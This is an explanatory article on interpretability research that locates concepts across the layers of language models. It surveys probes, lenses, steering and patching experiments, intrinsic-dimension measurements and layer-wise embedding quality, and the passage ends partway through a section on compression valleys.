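# Where concepts appear across the layers of a language model

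## What it means for a layer to carry a concept

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Almost all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, the largest has 48, and newer models often have more. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside these networks, and several of their findings, from different methods, suggest that abstract concepts are easiest to find in the middle layers, after the layers that combine the pieces of the input and before those that settle on the next word. The significance of this pattern depends on what "find" means, because a concept can be present at a layer in several senses, and each needs different evidence.

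### From text to a prediction

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. A lookup table then maps each token to an embedding, a vector that is usually several thousand numbers long. The model keeps one vector at each token position, starting with the embedding, and each layer updates it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value after a particular layer the hidden state at that layer and position.

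Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. At every position it computes a set of weights over that position and the ones before it, then adds up a weighted mix of what they hold; it never looks ahead, since the text to come does not exist yet. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small conventional network) works on each position separately and transforms what is there. Neither block replaces the hidden state. If h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, and h(0) the embedding, the next layer computes an update F and adds it:

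h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Each layer has its own weights, so F differs from layer to layer. Through attention, F also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions, which the shorthand leaves out. Applying the rule at every layer gives a final hidden state equal to the embedding plus one update per layer. What a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The hidden state after layer 20 is the embedding plus twenty updates, and any content in it may have come from any of them.

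After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The matrix has one row per token, and a token's score is the inner product of its row with the rescaled hidden state. Another function then turns the scores into probabilities. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) explain that the hidden state encodes little more than the current token at the first layer, while at the last layer one can read the next-token prediction directly from it. What the hidden state encodes at the layers in between is an open question.

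### One prompt, layer by layer

The code that Anthropic released with that study, *jacobian-lens*, uses the example prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". To complete it with "the euro", a model has to connect the boot shape to Italy and Italy to its currency, although the word "Italy" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The following path is plausible, but it is an illustration, not a measurement. At the word "boot", the hidden state starts as the embedding of a kind of footwear. Attention in the early layers brings in the preceding words, so the state comes to represent a country with that shape. A higher layer then adds a component for Italy. At the last word, "is", attention copies that component along with the request for a currency, and later layers add "euro". The final layers still have to select the next token, which may well be "the", with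 "euro" coming one step later.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives real readings for a similar prompt. It feeds "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, and inspects the hidden states with two lenses. A lens is a method that turns a hidden state from any layer into a ranked list of tokens. The logit lens does this by applying the unembedding early, as if the remaining layers did nothing. At lower layers it gives weak completions such as "been", "not" and "a"; "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens first corrects for the average effect of the remaining layers. It lists "Spiders" at layer 21, ranks it first from layer 22 to layer 24, and shifts to body parts such as "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. The exact layers matter little, because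 this is one prompt in one small model. But the two lenses place the same concept about five layers apart, so a reported depth is hard to interpret without knowing the method used to measure it.

### Concepts as directions

A hidden state is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Most work on concepts assumes that a concept corresponds, at least approximately, to a direction in that space. *J-Space* explains that a concept usually spreads over many neurons and that a single neuron may take part in several unrelated computations, so the simpler idea of one neuron per concept does not fit what researchers see.

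Gurnee and colleagues use a simple recipe for obtaining such a direction. They give the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, record the hidden state just before the reply, and subtract the average over 100 other concepts. For Italy:

v = h(Italy prompt) − average of h(prompts about 100 other concepts)

The remaining vector, v, represents what distinguishes Italy from other topics. The inner product of v with a new hidden state measures how much "Italy" that state contains. Adding a positive multiple of v to the state increases that amount, and subtracting the state's projection onto v removes it. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can hold more concepts than it has dimensions because their directions are not all perpendicular. This works as long as only a few concepts are active at once, though the directions overlap somewhat, so a strong signal for one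 concept can register faintly as another.

Treating concepts as directions is useful but imprecise. A direction found by contrasting prompts can capture whatever tends to accompany the concept in those prompts, such as food or football with Italy. A set of active directions also leaves out how the concepts relate. The directions for "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all be active without showing that the eight legs belong to the spider. Later layers change the geometry of the space as well as adding to it, so the direction for Italy at layer 10 may not represent Italy at layer 30. A search that doesn't find a concept may therefore have used the wrong direction.

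### Relative depth

Layer 12 is the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 but only a quarter of the way up the largest, so layer numbers are hard to compare across models. Researchers often use relative depth instead, which runs from 0 percent at the input to 100 percent at the output. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) plots measurements this way for models with 12 to 48 layers. Gurnee and colleagues do the same for Claude, sampling 25 evenly spaced layers and numbering them from 0 to 100. On this scale, "Spiders" ranks first in Gemma at roughly 65 to 71 percent. A depth profile is a curve of any measured quantity against layer, and relative depth lets researchers overlay profiles from different models.

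The conversion assumes that every step takes proportionally more layers in a deeper model, which may not be true. If joining word pieces into words took four layers in any model, it would end at 33 percent in a 12-layer model and at 8 percent in a 48-layer one, so the two would appear to differ even though the mechanism was the same. The percentages are also imprecise. With 25 sampled layers, neighbouring readings are about four percentage points apart, so a boundary reported at 38 percent could be a few points higher or lower.

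### Four different claims

Saying that layer 20 of a model "has" the concept of Italy could mean that an observer can decode Italy from the hidden state there, that layer 20 computes it, that later layers use it, or that the model could report it. Discussions of the middle layers often shift between these meanings.

Decoding is the easiest to establish. Researchers test for it with lenses and probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. If a probe can tell the Italy prompts from the Japan prompts at layer 20, that layer contains the information in a form the probe can extract. This result is correlational. As Gurnee and colleagues note, a probe may recover information that the model encodes but does not use. A powerful enough probe could even compute "Italy" itself from "country" and "boot", so it is better to keep probes simple, usually linear.

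The layer that computes a concept is harder to identify, because each layer adds its output to a running sum. Once some layer has written Italy into the sum, a probe can find it at every later layer until something cancels it, so a probe's success at layer 20 doesn't show that layer 20 computed it. The layers where a probe's accuracy rises are better evidence, but a layer may only have rearranged existing information into a form that a linear probe can pick up. Stronger evidence comes from removing one block's update and checking whether Italy disappears in later layers, or from tracing which earlier features contribute to it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, on the forum LessWrong, separates methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and puts the Jacobian lens in the first group. Such a lens can show that Italy is present without showing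 how the model arrived at it.

Testing whether later layers use a concept requires changing the hidden state during a run and watching the output. Researchers do this in three main ways:

- Ablation removes a direction, a component or a whole layer, to see what the model loses.
- Activation patching replaces part of a hidden state with the corresponding part from another run.
- Steering adds a concept's direction to the hidden state during a run.

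If later layers rely on Italy, then swapping it for Japan should turn "euro" into "yen". Gurnee and colleagues tried this kind of swap on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". They swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, left the rest of the hidden state alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6. The spider direction might contain a trace of the number 8, in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, they also swapped the answers themselves, at different ranges of layers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it works out the number.

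Interventions can also mislead. If an ablation changes nothing, other components may have compensated for the loss, a known effect called self-repair. A successful steering experiment shows that later layers can respond to a direction, though perhaps at a strength that never occurs in ordinary text.

The same study has a clear case of a concept that is readable but unused in some tasks. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish that never named the language. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether the task was to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or notice an inserted French sentence. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", Claude named the language as French, and the famous author it gave changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed the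 French sentence. Continuing a Spanish text requires the information that the text is Spanish, so the model must also hold that information in another form that the swap didn't change. Evidence that a model uses a concept therefore applies only to the representation and the task that were tested.

Reportability needs another test. The direct one is to ask the model, but its answer is weak evidence because it can often guess well from the surrounding text. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by planting a concept that the text didn't hint at. They told Claude that they might inject a thought, added the direction for "lightning" across the user's message, and asked what it detected. Claude named lightning, and across 100 concepts it named the injected one in most trials.

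A model can also use information that is not in this reportable form. When Claude continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right column, though no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear once a question called for the character count.

### Layer and position

A concept's location has two coordinates, layer and token position, because every layer holds one hidden state per token. In the prompt about the boot, Italy can therefore be present in one hidden state and absent from a neighbouring one. It cannot form at "country", because "boot" comes later and attention cannot reach it from there. The full description is first available at "boot", so the sample code in *jacobian-lens* reads that token, the second-to-last, rather than "is", the position from which the model predicts the answer.

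An attention block can only read what earlier layers have produced at the other positions, so copying a concept from one position to another takes at least one more layer. If the model first represents Italy at "boot" in layer 20, that representation can reach "is" in layer 21 at the earliest, and the model needs further layers to find the currency there. Someone who looks only at the last word would first see Italy at the layer that copied it and might mistake that for the layer that computed it.

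*Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarizes an experiment that illustrates the two axes. Researchers gave GPT-2 and Pythia, both older open models, text that conflicted with a fact the models had learned. In the early layers, the learned fact was mainly at the position of the subject and the conflicting information at the position of the attribute. The models combined the two only in later layers, at the last position. The 2026 study of Claude later identified a small group of attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) that relay concepts from one position to another.

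Studies differ in which token positions they sample. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, use only the last token of each 20-word text when they measure the geometry of hidden states. Lad and colleagues average their measurements over a million tokens. Gurnee and colleagues often read single positions but swap concepts at all of them. Because of these differences, two studies can find the same concept at different layers without contradicting each other about the model.

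### Three ways of dividing the stack

These three groups have each proposed a division of the stack into stages. Gurnee and colleagues borrow the names of theirs from neuroscience. Lad and colleagues proposed four stages in 2024, on the basis of GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models. Cheng and Antonello suggested two phases the same year, and *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) has since restated that division. Lined up by approximate depth, they look like this:

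| Part of the stack | Three stages (Gurnee and colleagues) | Four stages (Lad and colleagues) | Two phases (Cheng and Antonello) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Sensory: processes the input before unspoken concepts become readable | Detokenization: joins word pieces and neighbouring tokens into words and entities | Abstraction: composes the input into richer features |
| Early to middle | Workspace: holds abstract concepts that persist from token to token | Feature engineering: builds up features of meaning from context | Abstraction, continued |
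| Middle to late | Workspace, continued | Prediction ensembling: many components together turn features into candidate next tokens | Prediction: narrows the representation toward the next token |
| Final | Motor: represents the token about to come out | Residual sharpening: clears away leftover features and adjusts confidence | Prediction, continued |

The rows match only loosely. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between their stages are fuzzy, that more than one stage can run at once, and that the stages describe averages, so a model may process a particular kind of token differently. Gurnee and colleagues found more gradual transitions in some models and acknowledge drawing the line between workspace and motor layers somewhat after the fact.

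The two schemes differ most in the second half of the stack. In the four-stage scheme, the model starts turning meanings into next-token candidates about halfway up, while in the three-stage scheme, the workspace runs from about 38 percent of the way up to about 92 percent. Both can be right because layers add to a shared vector, so a hidden state at 70 percent can contain both "Italy" and a strengthening representation of "euro". Which one a study finds there depends on what it was designed to measure.

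## What classifiers can read from each layer

Probes are the most common tool for locating information inside a language model, and much of the early evidence about layers came from them. They take little compute to train, and training finds a concept's direction, so researchers don't have to guess it beforehand. Most probing studies find that simple properties become readable in earlier layers than complex ones, but their results vary more on which layer is best.

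### One probe per layer

To find where Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer model from Meta, represents the properties of everyday objects, Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, gave the model 300 two-word texts such as "An apple". Volunteers in an earlier study had listed features of each object, for instance that an apple is edible. Bogdan saved the hidden state at the object's name as it entered each layer, then trained a separate linear classifier for every layer and feature. Such a classifier computes

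score = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state, and it predicts "edible" if the score is above zero. Training chooses the vector w and the number b, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. Each classifier learned from five sixths of the objects and then had to label the remaining sixth, and rotating the split gave every object a turn in the test set. The accuracy on unseen objects is the layer's score in the depth profile.

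Each layer gets its own w, so equal scores at layers 10 and 20 do not show that both layers use the same direction. To test that, a researcher has to apply the layer-10 probe to layer 20 and see whether it still works.

Comparing many profiles by eye is hard, so Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reduced each one to a single number, the expected layer. Their probes are cumulative: the probe for layer 3 sees a weighted mix of layers 0 to 3, so each probe has one more layer to draw on than the last. A layer's gain is the improvement it brings, and the expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by gain:

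gain(l) = score(l) − score(l−1)

expected layer = [sum of l × gain(l)] / [sum of gain(l)], for every l from 1 upward

Suppose the probes score 0.50, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.86 at layers 0 to 3. The gains are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.01, and the expected layer is

(1 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.01) / (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.01) = 0.53 / 0.36 ≈ 1.47

The average excludes the 0.50 at layer 0, because the probe can reach that score from the embeddings alone. The result therefore covers only the examples that need some processing by the model, and it means that these typically become readable between layers 1 and 2.

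A single number can't fully describe where a property appears. In this example, the highest score comes at layer 3, but layer 2 is within 0.01 of it, so someone could defend 1.47, 2 or 3 as the answer. The expected layer can also shift when later layers lower the score. Tenney and colleagues found that this sometimes happens in the last layer or two, because the extra layer gives the probe distracting features to overfit. If a fourth layer lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.80, its gain would be −0.06 and the expected layer would fall to 0.97, although nothing about layers 1 to 3 had changed.

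### Syntax and meaning in BERT

Tenney and colleagues used these measures on BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words and, unlike GPT-2 or Claude, uses the text on both sides of a word. Their eight tasks came from traditional language-processing software, in which one program labels parts of speech, the next works out the grammar, and later ones deal with meaning. In the 24-layer version of BERT, information became readable in roughly that order: parts of speech, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The 12-layer version had the same general order, at about the same relative depths. Syntactic information tended to be concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread across most of the model.

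The order is an average, and single sentences can break it. In a test sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", Tenney and colleagues found that the probes first label "toronto" as a place, then switch to "organization", meaning the sports team, over layers 3 to 7. The probes already identify Toronto as the one being "smoked" by layer 2 or 3. Here the semantic role comes before the entity type, the reverse of the usual order, and may well have helped to correct the entity type.

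Niu and colleagues objected in 2022 that the order depends on the measure, and the 2019 results already show how large this effect can be. Besides the gains, Tenney and colleagues recorded how much weight a probe with access to all the layers learned to put on each one. In the 24-layer BERT, the gains were mostly largest in layers 1 to 7, but the weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Neither measure is wrong, but they define "early" differently. Tenney and colleagues explain that a probe can guess many examples early from shallow statistics, while the difficult ones need much higher layers. Parts of speech are an extreme case, since 89 percent of the labels are correct at layer 0. Entity types look early by expected layer because many names need little context, yet the weights for that task lean slightly towards the high layers.

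De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, studied a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. They found that even for a single task, part-of-speech tagging, different layers specialise in different aspects. They suggest combining layers instead of choosing the one with the best overall score. If one grammatical task involves several layers, a single depth for "syntax" is at best a summary.

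### Harder concepts in Llama

In 2024 Jin and colleagues gave the name "concept depth" to the idea that harder concepts become readable in later layers. Bogdan's experiments from the following year allow a fairly direct test, because they use short texts of increasing complexity in one model. In the 28-layer Llama, the peaks came in the expected order:

| Property | Example | Peak layers | Relative depth |
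|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of one object | "An apple": is it edible? | 2–7 | 7–25% |
| Relation between two items | "A church and organ": are they related? | 8–12 | 29–43% |
| Analogy among four objects | "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken": is it valid? | 10–15 | 36–54% |

The peak layer differs clearly between concepts involving one object and those involving two, but less between relations and analogies, whose ranges overlap. Some invalid analogies were easy to spot because they broke up the pairs, as in "a seed and a chicken". Others kept the pairs but reversed one, as in "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg", so a probe had to detect the analogy itself. Probes for both kinds peaked slightly later than those for simple relations.

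These results fit the idea of concept depth but don't fully isolate difficulty. The texts also differ in how many words the model has to combine. Combining words takes extra layers, so a simple fact about two words may have to appear later than a subtle fact about one. A cleaner test would hold the number of words fixed and vary only the concept's difficulty.

Grammar fits the pattern less well. Probes for past, present and future tense peaked at layers 3 to 5, and probes for ungrammatical phrases such as "I are" peaked at layers 3 and 4. But probes got better at telling simple from perfect tenses up to layer 14, then levelled off, and Bogdan regards the grammar results as inconclusive. These results only partly support the BERT finding that syntax precedes meaning, because probes can read that an apple is edible about as early as they can read a verb's tense.

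Classifiers read features of single objects best in the early layers, then less well, then slightly better again in the final layers. Bogdan suggests that the model moves on to more abstract content in between, and that the late rise occurs because it returns to concrete content to predict the next word.

### Two peaks in a larger model

Bogdan repeated several of the tests on Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. The larger model did about as well on the easy tests and better on the hard ones. Its profiles for relations and analogies had a different shape, with peaks at layers 12 to 16 and 25 to 33 and a dip between them. This pattern appeared in all four relation and analogy tests and was clearest in the updates that the attention and MLP blocks add to the residual stream.

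In the smaller model, relations and analogies have a single peak, between layers 8 and 15. This matches the larger model's first peak by layer number but its second by relative depth, since the first falls at 15 to 20 percent of the larger model's depth and the second at 31 to 41 percent. Two studies of the same pair of models could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the concepts had moved, if one compared layer numbers and the other compared relative depth.

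A test with longer texts may help explain the dip. Bogdan added about 100 words of unrelated filler after the target phrase and probed the last word of the filler. Probes could still predict, well above chance, whether the two items in the opening sentence were related, though they worked best at deeper layers than before. In the 70B model, this information became easier to read during the dip and was easiest to read at around layers 33 to 35, close to the second peak. Bogdan speculates that the model may run two hierarchies, one for the current phrase and another for the wider context, or that it may go back and revise its representation of the phrase based on that context.

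The evidence that size causes the second peak is weak. It comes from two models, and the larger one is also from a later release and had extra training to follow instructions. Models of intermediate sizes from one family would be a better test.

In layers 40 to 70 of the large model, the attention updates alternated from layer to layer between carrying a lot of information about the relation and carrying much less. Mostly the same layers carried more information in each test, which did not happen in the small model. A study that sampled every second layer could therefore get a misleading profile of the attention updates. Hidden states are less affected because they are running sums of the updates.

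### Recalling facts about the elements

The objects in those tests appear in the text, but Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, studied facts that a model has to supply from memory. They wrote prompts about 50 chemical elements in 11 wordings, such as "The atomic number of Mg is". At each layer of several Llama models, they trained a linear regression to predict the number from the hidden state at the last token. They scored it by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect.

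R² was already high in the intermediate layers, before the model was close to giving the answer. When Lei and Cooper applied the logit lens to the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, the token "12" reached the top 50 only in much later layers. Words that require less reasoning, such as "and", entered the top 50 in earlier layers. Lei and Cooper conclude that the intermediate layers hold the fact and later layers put it into words.

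Part of this gap probably comes from the difference between the methods. The regression learned a separate direction for each layer, while the logit lens used the same unembedding throughout, so the lens could miss a fact that the middle layers store in another form. The comparison does show that the fact can be read linearly in layers before the unembedding can detect it, but it is weaker evidence of how many layers the model takes to get from recalling a number to choosing a token.

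A second comparison avoids this difficulty by using the same kind of probe for two sets of prompts. In one set, the fact itself came next. The other set asked questions, which the model would normally start answering with a word like "The". In the later layers, probes for an element's group (its column in the periodic table) did worse on the questions, and the difference grew with depth. So in the final layers, the upcoming word affects what a probe can read, even when the model will need the fact a few tokens later. The effect was stronger in smaller models.

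Lei and Cooper also tested whether probes could read facts that the prompt hadn't asked for. Up to the intermediate layers, probes could read an element's group equally well whether the prompt asked for its group or its atomic number. In the later layers, the group became much harder to read from the atomic-number prompts. Lei and Cooper take this to mean that a model recalls related facts together in the middle layers and then narrows down to the one it needs. The evidence for the narrowing is stronger than the evidence for the recall. Both kinds of prompt name the element, so a probe may be able to identify magnesium, for example, and match it to the right group even if the model hasn't recalled the group. With 11 wordings per element, this is a real risk unless the split between training and test data keeps all the prompts about an element together.

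The probes' directions give some further support. In Llama-3.1-70B, the directions for different attributes were fairly similar in the intermediate layers and less similar in later ones. Some similarity is inevitable because atomic mass nearly always increases with atomic number, but that correlation is the same at every layer, so it cannot explain why the similarity changes with depth.

### Whether the middle gives the best features

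A text embedding is a single vector that summarizes a whole passage. Search engines and classifiers use embeddings to compare passages, and engineers had usually taken them from the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark, including classification, clustering and judging how similar two sentences are. Their models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which is not a transformer. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last, by 2 to 16 percent on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

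They suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised in the training objective, and that learning to predict the next item produces the pattern. An image model trained to predict the next patch of a picture also did best in its middle layers, while four image models trained in other ways kept improving through to the last layer. BERT does not fit this explanation well, because it does not predict next tokens but still did better before its last layer.

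Later work gives stronger evidence against reading from the last layer than for reading from the middle. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. They compared the hidden state with seven other vectors computed inside each layer. The best depth to read from was about 70 percent in Qwen3 and near 50 percent in the other two families, which agrees well with Skean and colleagues. However, reading the hidden state at 60 percent depth instead of the last layer changed accuracy by only −1.1 to +1.3 percentage points.

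The larger gains came from reading the output of the normalization step just before the MLP block. At 60 percent depth, this improved every model by 2.0 to 3.5 points. The step only rescales the hidden state, so it probably helps by making existing information easier for a linear classifier to use. For example, it may stop a few tokens with very large vectors from dominating the average over the text. If so, some differences between layers in other studies could also reflect the scale of the vectors more than their content.

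*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) contradicts the middle-layer result more directly. On the same family of benchmarks, scores rose from the early to the middle layers, then fell before recovering near the top. The best layer was usually among the last few but, as in the other study, often not the very last.

The way a study combines many token vectors into one may account for some of the disagreement. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) compared these readout methods in 25 small models, none above 581 million parameters. When they averaged over all tokens, 61.1 percent of runs peaked early. When they used a special summary token instead, 66.8 percent peaked late. An average can pick up evidence from individual words as soon as it appears, but a summary token contains that evidence only after attention has moved it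 there. Most of these models were encoders like BERT, so the percentages may not carry over to chat models, but they show that changing the readout alone can move the peak from early layers to late ones. In 383 comparisons among the encoders, the last layer was best only 23.5 percent of the time.

### From readable to used

A probe can learn a task by itself, so a researcher has to rule this out before asking whether the model uses what the probe reads. Bogdan's test of related words has 60 pairs in two orders, or 120 texts, while the hidden states have thousands of dimensions. In that many dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always fit any labelling of 120 points, even a random one. Only its score on unseen examples is informative, and even that can mislead if the same words appear in training and testing.

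A control task measures how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, such as 1 for "apple" and 0 for "organ", and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The model cannot have learned these labels, so any success comes from memorisation by the probe. A score of 0.90 on the real task is weak evidence about the model if the probe also scores 0.85 on the control, and much stronger evidence if the control score is 0.55. The control has to be repeated at every layer because early hidden states stay close to the word itself, which can make memorising easier there and make accuracy appear to peak closer to the input.

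Careful test sets can also help rule out simpler explanations for a probe's accuracy. In one relation test, Bogdan paired animals with foods and trained probes to predict whether the animal would eat the food. He trained the probes only on herbivores and tested them on carnivores, or the reverse, so the correct answer for every food flipped. A probe that had learned only that leaves get eaten would have failed. Accuracy still peaked at about layer 10, which is fairly good evidence that the hidden state contains the relation as well as the two words.

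Probes can also miss information that a layer holds. Lei and Cooper found that the groups of the periodic table form a ring in the intermediate layers, with the last group next to the first. A linear regression on group number, from 1 to 18, fits a ring badly, so its R² may understate what the layer holds. A low score is evidence against the kind of linear representation the probe was built to find, but weaker evidence against other kinds of representation.

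Information can also outlast its use, because it stays in the residual stream until something cancels it, and attention can copy it to positions where it serves no obvious purpose. Bogdan's buried phrases may be an example. The relation between churches and organs is still readable 100 words later, although the filler has nothing to do with either. It might remain because it would be useful if the topic returned, or simply because nothing removed it, and a probe gives the same score either way. The fading of unrequested facts about the elements shows that some information does disappear, but persistence is common enough that a high score in a late layer is weak evidence that the model uses the information there.

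Interventions are better than probes at distinguishing information the model uses from information that is merely readable. In the models Lei and Cooper studied, probes could read the facts well in both the intermediate and the last layers. But when they replaced the last token's hidden state in the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B to change which element it represented, the edit worked from about layer 20, and errors rose sharply after layer 30. One likely reason is that the numerical answer was not always the first token of the reply. When it came later, the model also needed the hidden states at other positions, which the edit had not changed.

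## The geometry of hidden states and its match with brain recordings

A probe can find only properties that a researcher has thought to label. Two other methods avoid this limit. One measures the shape of the cloud of points formed by the hidden states at each layer, and the other measures how well each layer predicts the brain activity of people who read or heard the same text. Both often point to intermediate layers, but neither measures concepts directly, so their results are harder to interpret than a probe's.

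### Counting directions in a cloud of points

A hidden state in Llama-3-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, but the hidden states that ordinary text produces don't fill all 4,096 dimensions. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent directions in which it varies locally. For example, each point on a crumpled sheet of paper has three coordinates, but the sheet's intrinsic dimension is two because there are only two independent directions to move along its surface.

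Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, estimate it from the distances between neighbours. For each point, they take the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour, the distance r₂ to its second nearest, and the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. This ratio depends on the dimension because the volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power d. Doubling the radius gives four times as much room in two dimensions and about a million times as much in 20. In a high-dimensional cloud, a slightly larger ball is therefore likely to contain the second neighbour, and μ is close to 1. If the points are spread evenly around each location, the average of log μ is 1/d, which gives the estimate

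d ≈ 1 / (average of log μ)

If the average, in natural logarithms, is 0.05, the intrinsic dimension is about 1/0.05 = 20, and the second neighbour is typically about 5 percent farther away than the first. An average of 0.5 would give a dimension of 2.

The estimate depends on scale. The closest hidden states may differ mostly by noise, which inflates the estimate, just as a sheet of paper is a three-dimensional tangle of fibres under a microscope. Distant neighbours also cause errors, because the cloud curves. Researchers therefore compare several neighbourhood sizes and look for a range where the estimate is stable. Some also use more neighbours. For example, *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same inverse average to the distances of the 20 nearest.

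### A peak on the way up

Valeriani and colleagues worked mainly with transformers trained on proteins and images. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, then studied five language models, each with 32 layers. They took 20-token sequences from three collections of text and represented each sequence by the hidden state at its last token. In nearly all of these models, the intrinsic dimension rises early and then falls:

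| Models | Input | Main peak | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, three sizes | Proteins | First third of the stack, reaching 20 to 32 | Falls to between 5 and 7, then rises near the output |
| Image GPT, three sizes | Images | Before about 40% depth, reaching 25 to 32 | Falls to about 22; the two larger models have a second, shallower peak |
| Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B | Text | From layer 6 or 7 to about layer 20 | Second peak near the output, usually smaller |
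| OPT-6.7B | Text | Layers 17 to 23 | Smaller second peak near the output |

The main peak runs from about 20 to 62 percent of the way through the layers in four of the language models and from 53 to 72 percent in OPT. Even at the peak, the dimension is in the tens, far below 4,096.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the peak depends on the content of the text by shuffling the tokens of each collection before cutting it into sequences. This keeps the frequency of every word but destroys grammar and sense. The intrinsic dimension then stayed low at every layer, which is a little surprising, because shuffled text is in one way more varied than real text, since any word can follow any other. Untrained models had no peak either, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. The peak must come from something the trained model does with coherent text. But shuffling removes grammar, meaning and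 predictability together, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them matters.

In the layers of the peak, probes became worse at recovering the length of a sentence or the particular words in it, but they reached or approached their best accuracy at detecting swapped words, implausible word choices and clauses in the wrong order. Accuracy on these detection tasks mostly stayed high in later layers. The peak therefore marks where such information becomes available, and it doesn't show that later layers have less of it.

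Cheng and colleagues also found that an earlier peak correlated with better next-token prediction across 15 pairings of a model with a text collection. They suggest a model that finishes analysing its input sooner has more layers left to refine the prediction. However, the pairings include only five models, which also differ in training data and design.

### Before or after the peak

The two studies reach different conclusions about where meaning appears. Valeriani and colleagues place it in the low-dimensional layers after the peak. In the protein models, they checked whether a protein's nearest neighbours were its distant evolutionary relatives. The overlap was about 0.8 on the low plateau and 0.4 in the last layer. Image models grouped pictures of the same kind of object best at about 40 percent depth, near the minimum. Similarly, in a preliminary test, Llama-2-70B grouped sentences by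 sentiment best at a minimum about 30 percent of the way up.

Cheng and colleagues instead found that meaning became available during the peak. They suggest that the methods may explain part of the difference, since Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all tokens and judged meaning by nearest neighbours, while their own study used the last token and trained classifiers. The choice between neighbours and classifiers could matter a great deal, because a classifier can use one informative direction and ignore the rest, while nearest neighbours depend on every direction. Suppose sentiment varies along one direction while 30 others vary with topic, style and wording. A classifier can still detect the sentiment, but two positive reviews may be far apart. If later layers reduce the other variation, sentiment will start to determine which reviews are neighbours. Both findings could then be correct,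 with meaning becoming available to a classifier during the peak and having more effect on nearest neighbours after it. Running both tests on the same hidden states would show whether this is the explanation.

### Expanded and compressed at once

Other researchers describe the middle layers as a "compression valley", which seems to contradict a peak in dimension. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measure a different cloud. They take a single text and stack the hidden states of its tokens into a matrix, one row per token. A standard decomposition gives the matrix's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how much of the total size lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The entropy of their squared shares summarizes the spread:

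p(j) = σ(j)² / (sum of all σ²)

H = −[sum of p(j) × log p(j)]

If 100 token vectors have equal length and are all perpendicular to each other, every share is 0.01 and the entropy is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If they all lie along one line, the entropy is zero. In trained models, the entropy drops sharply after the early layers and recovers near the output.

The main cause is a single token, a special marker that most models place at the start of the text. In the early layers, its hidden state grows to a thousand or more times its usual size. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a vector this large must lower the entropy. In the example above, making one of the 100 vectors 100 times longer raises the first share to at least 10,000/10,099, or 99 percent. The entropy falls from 6.6 bits to about 0.14, although the other 99 vectors are unchanged.

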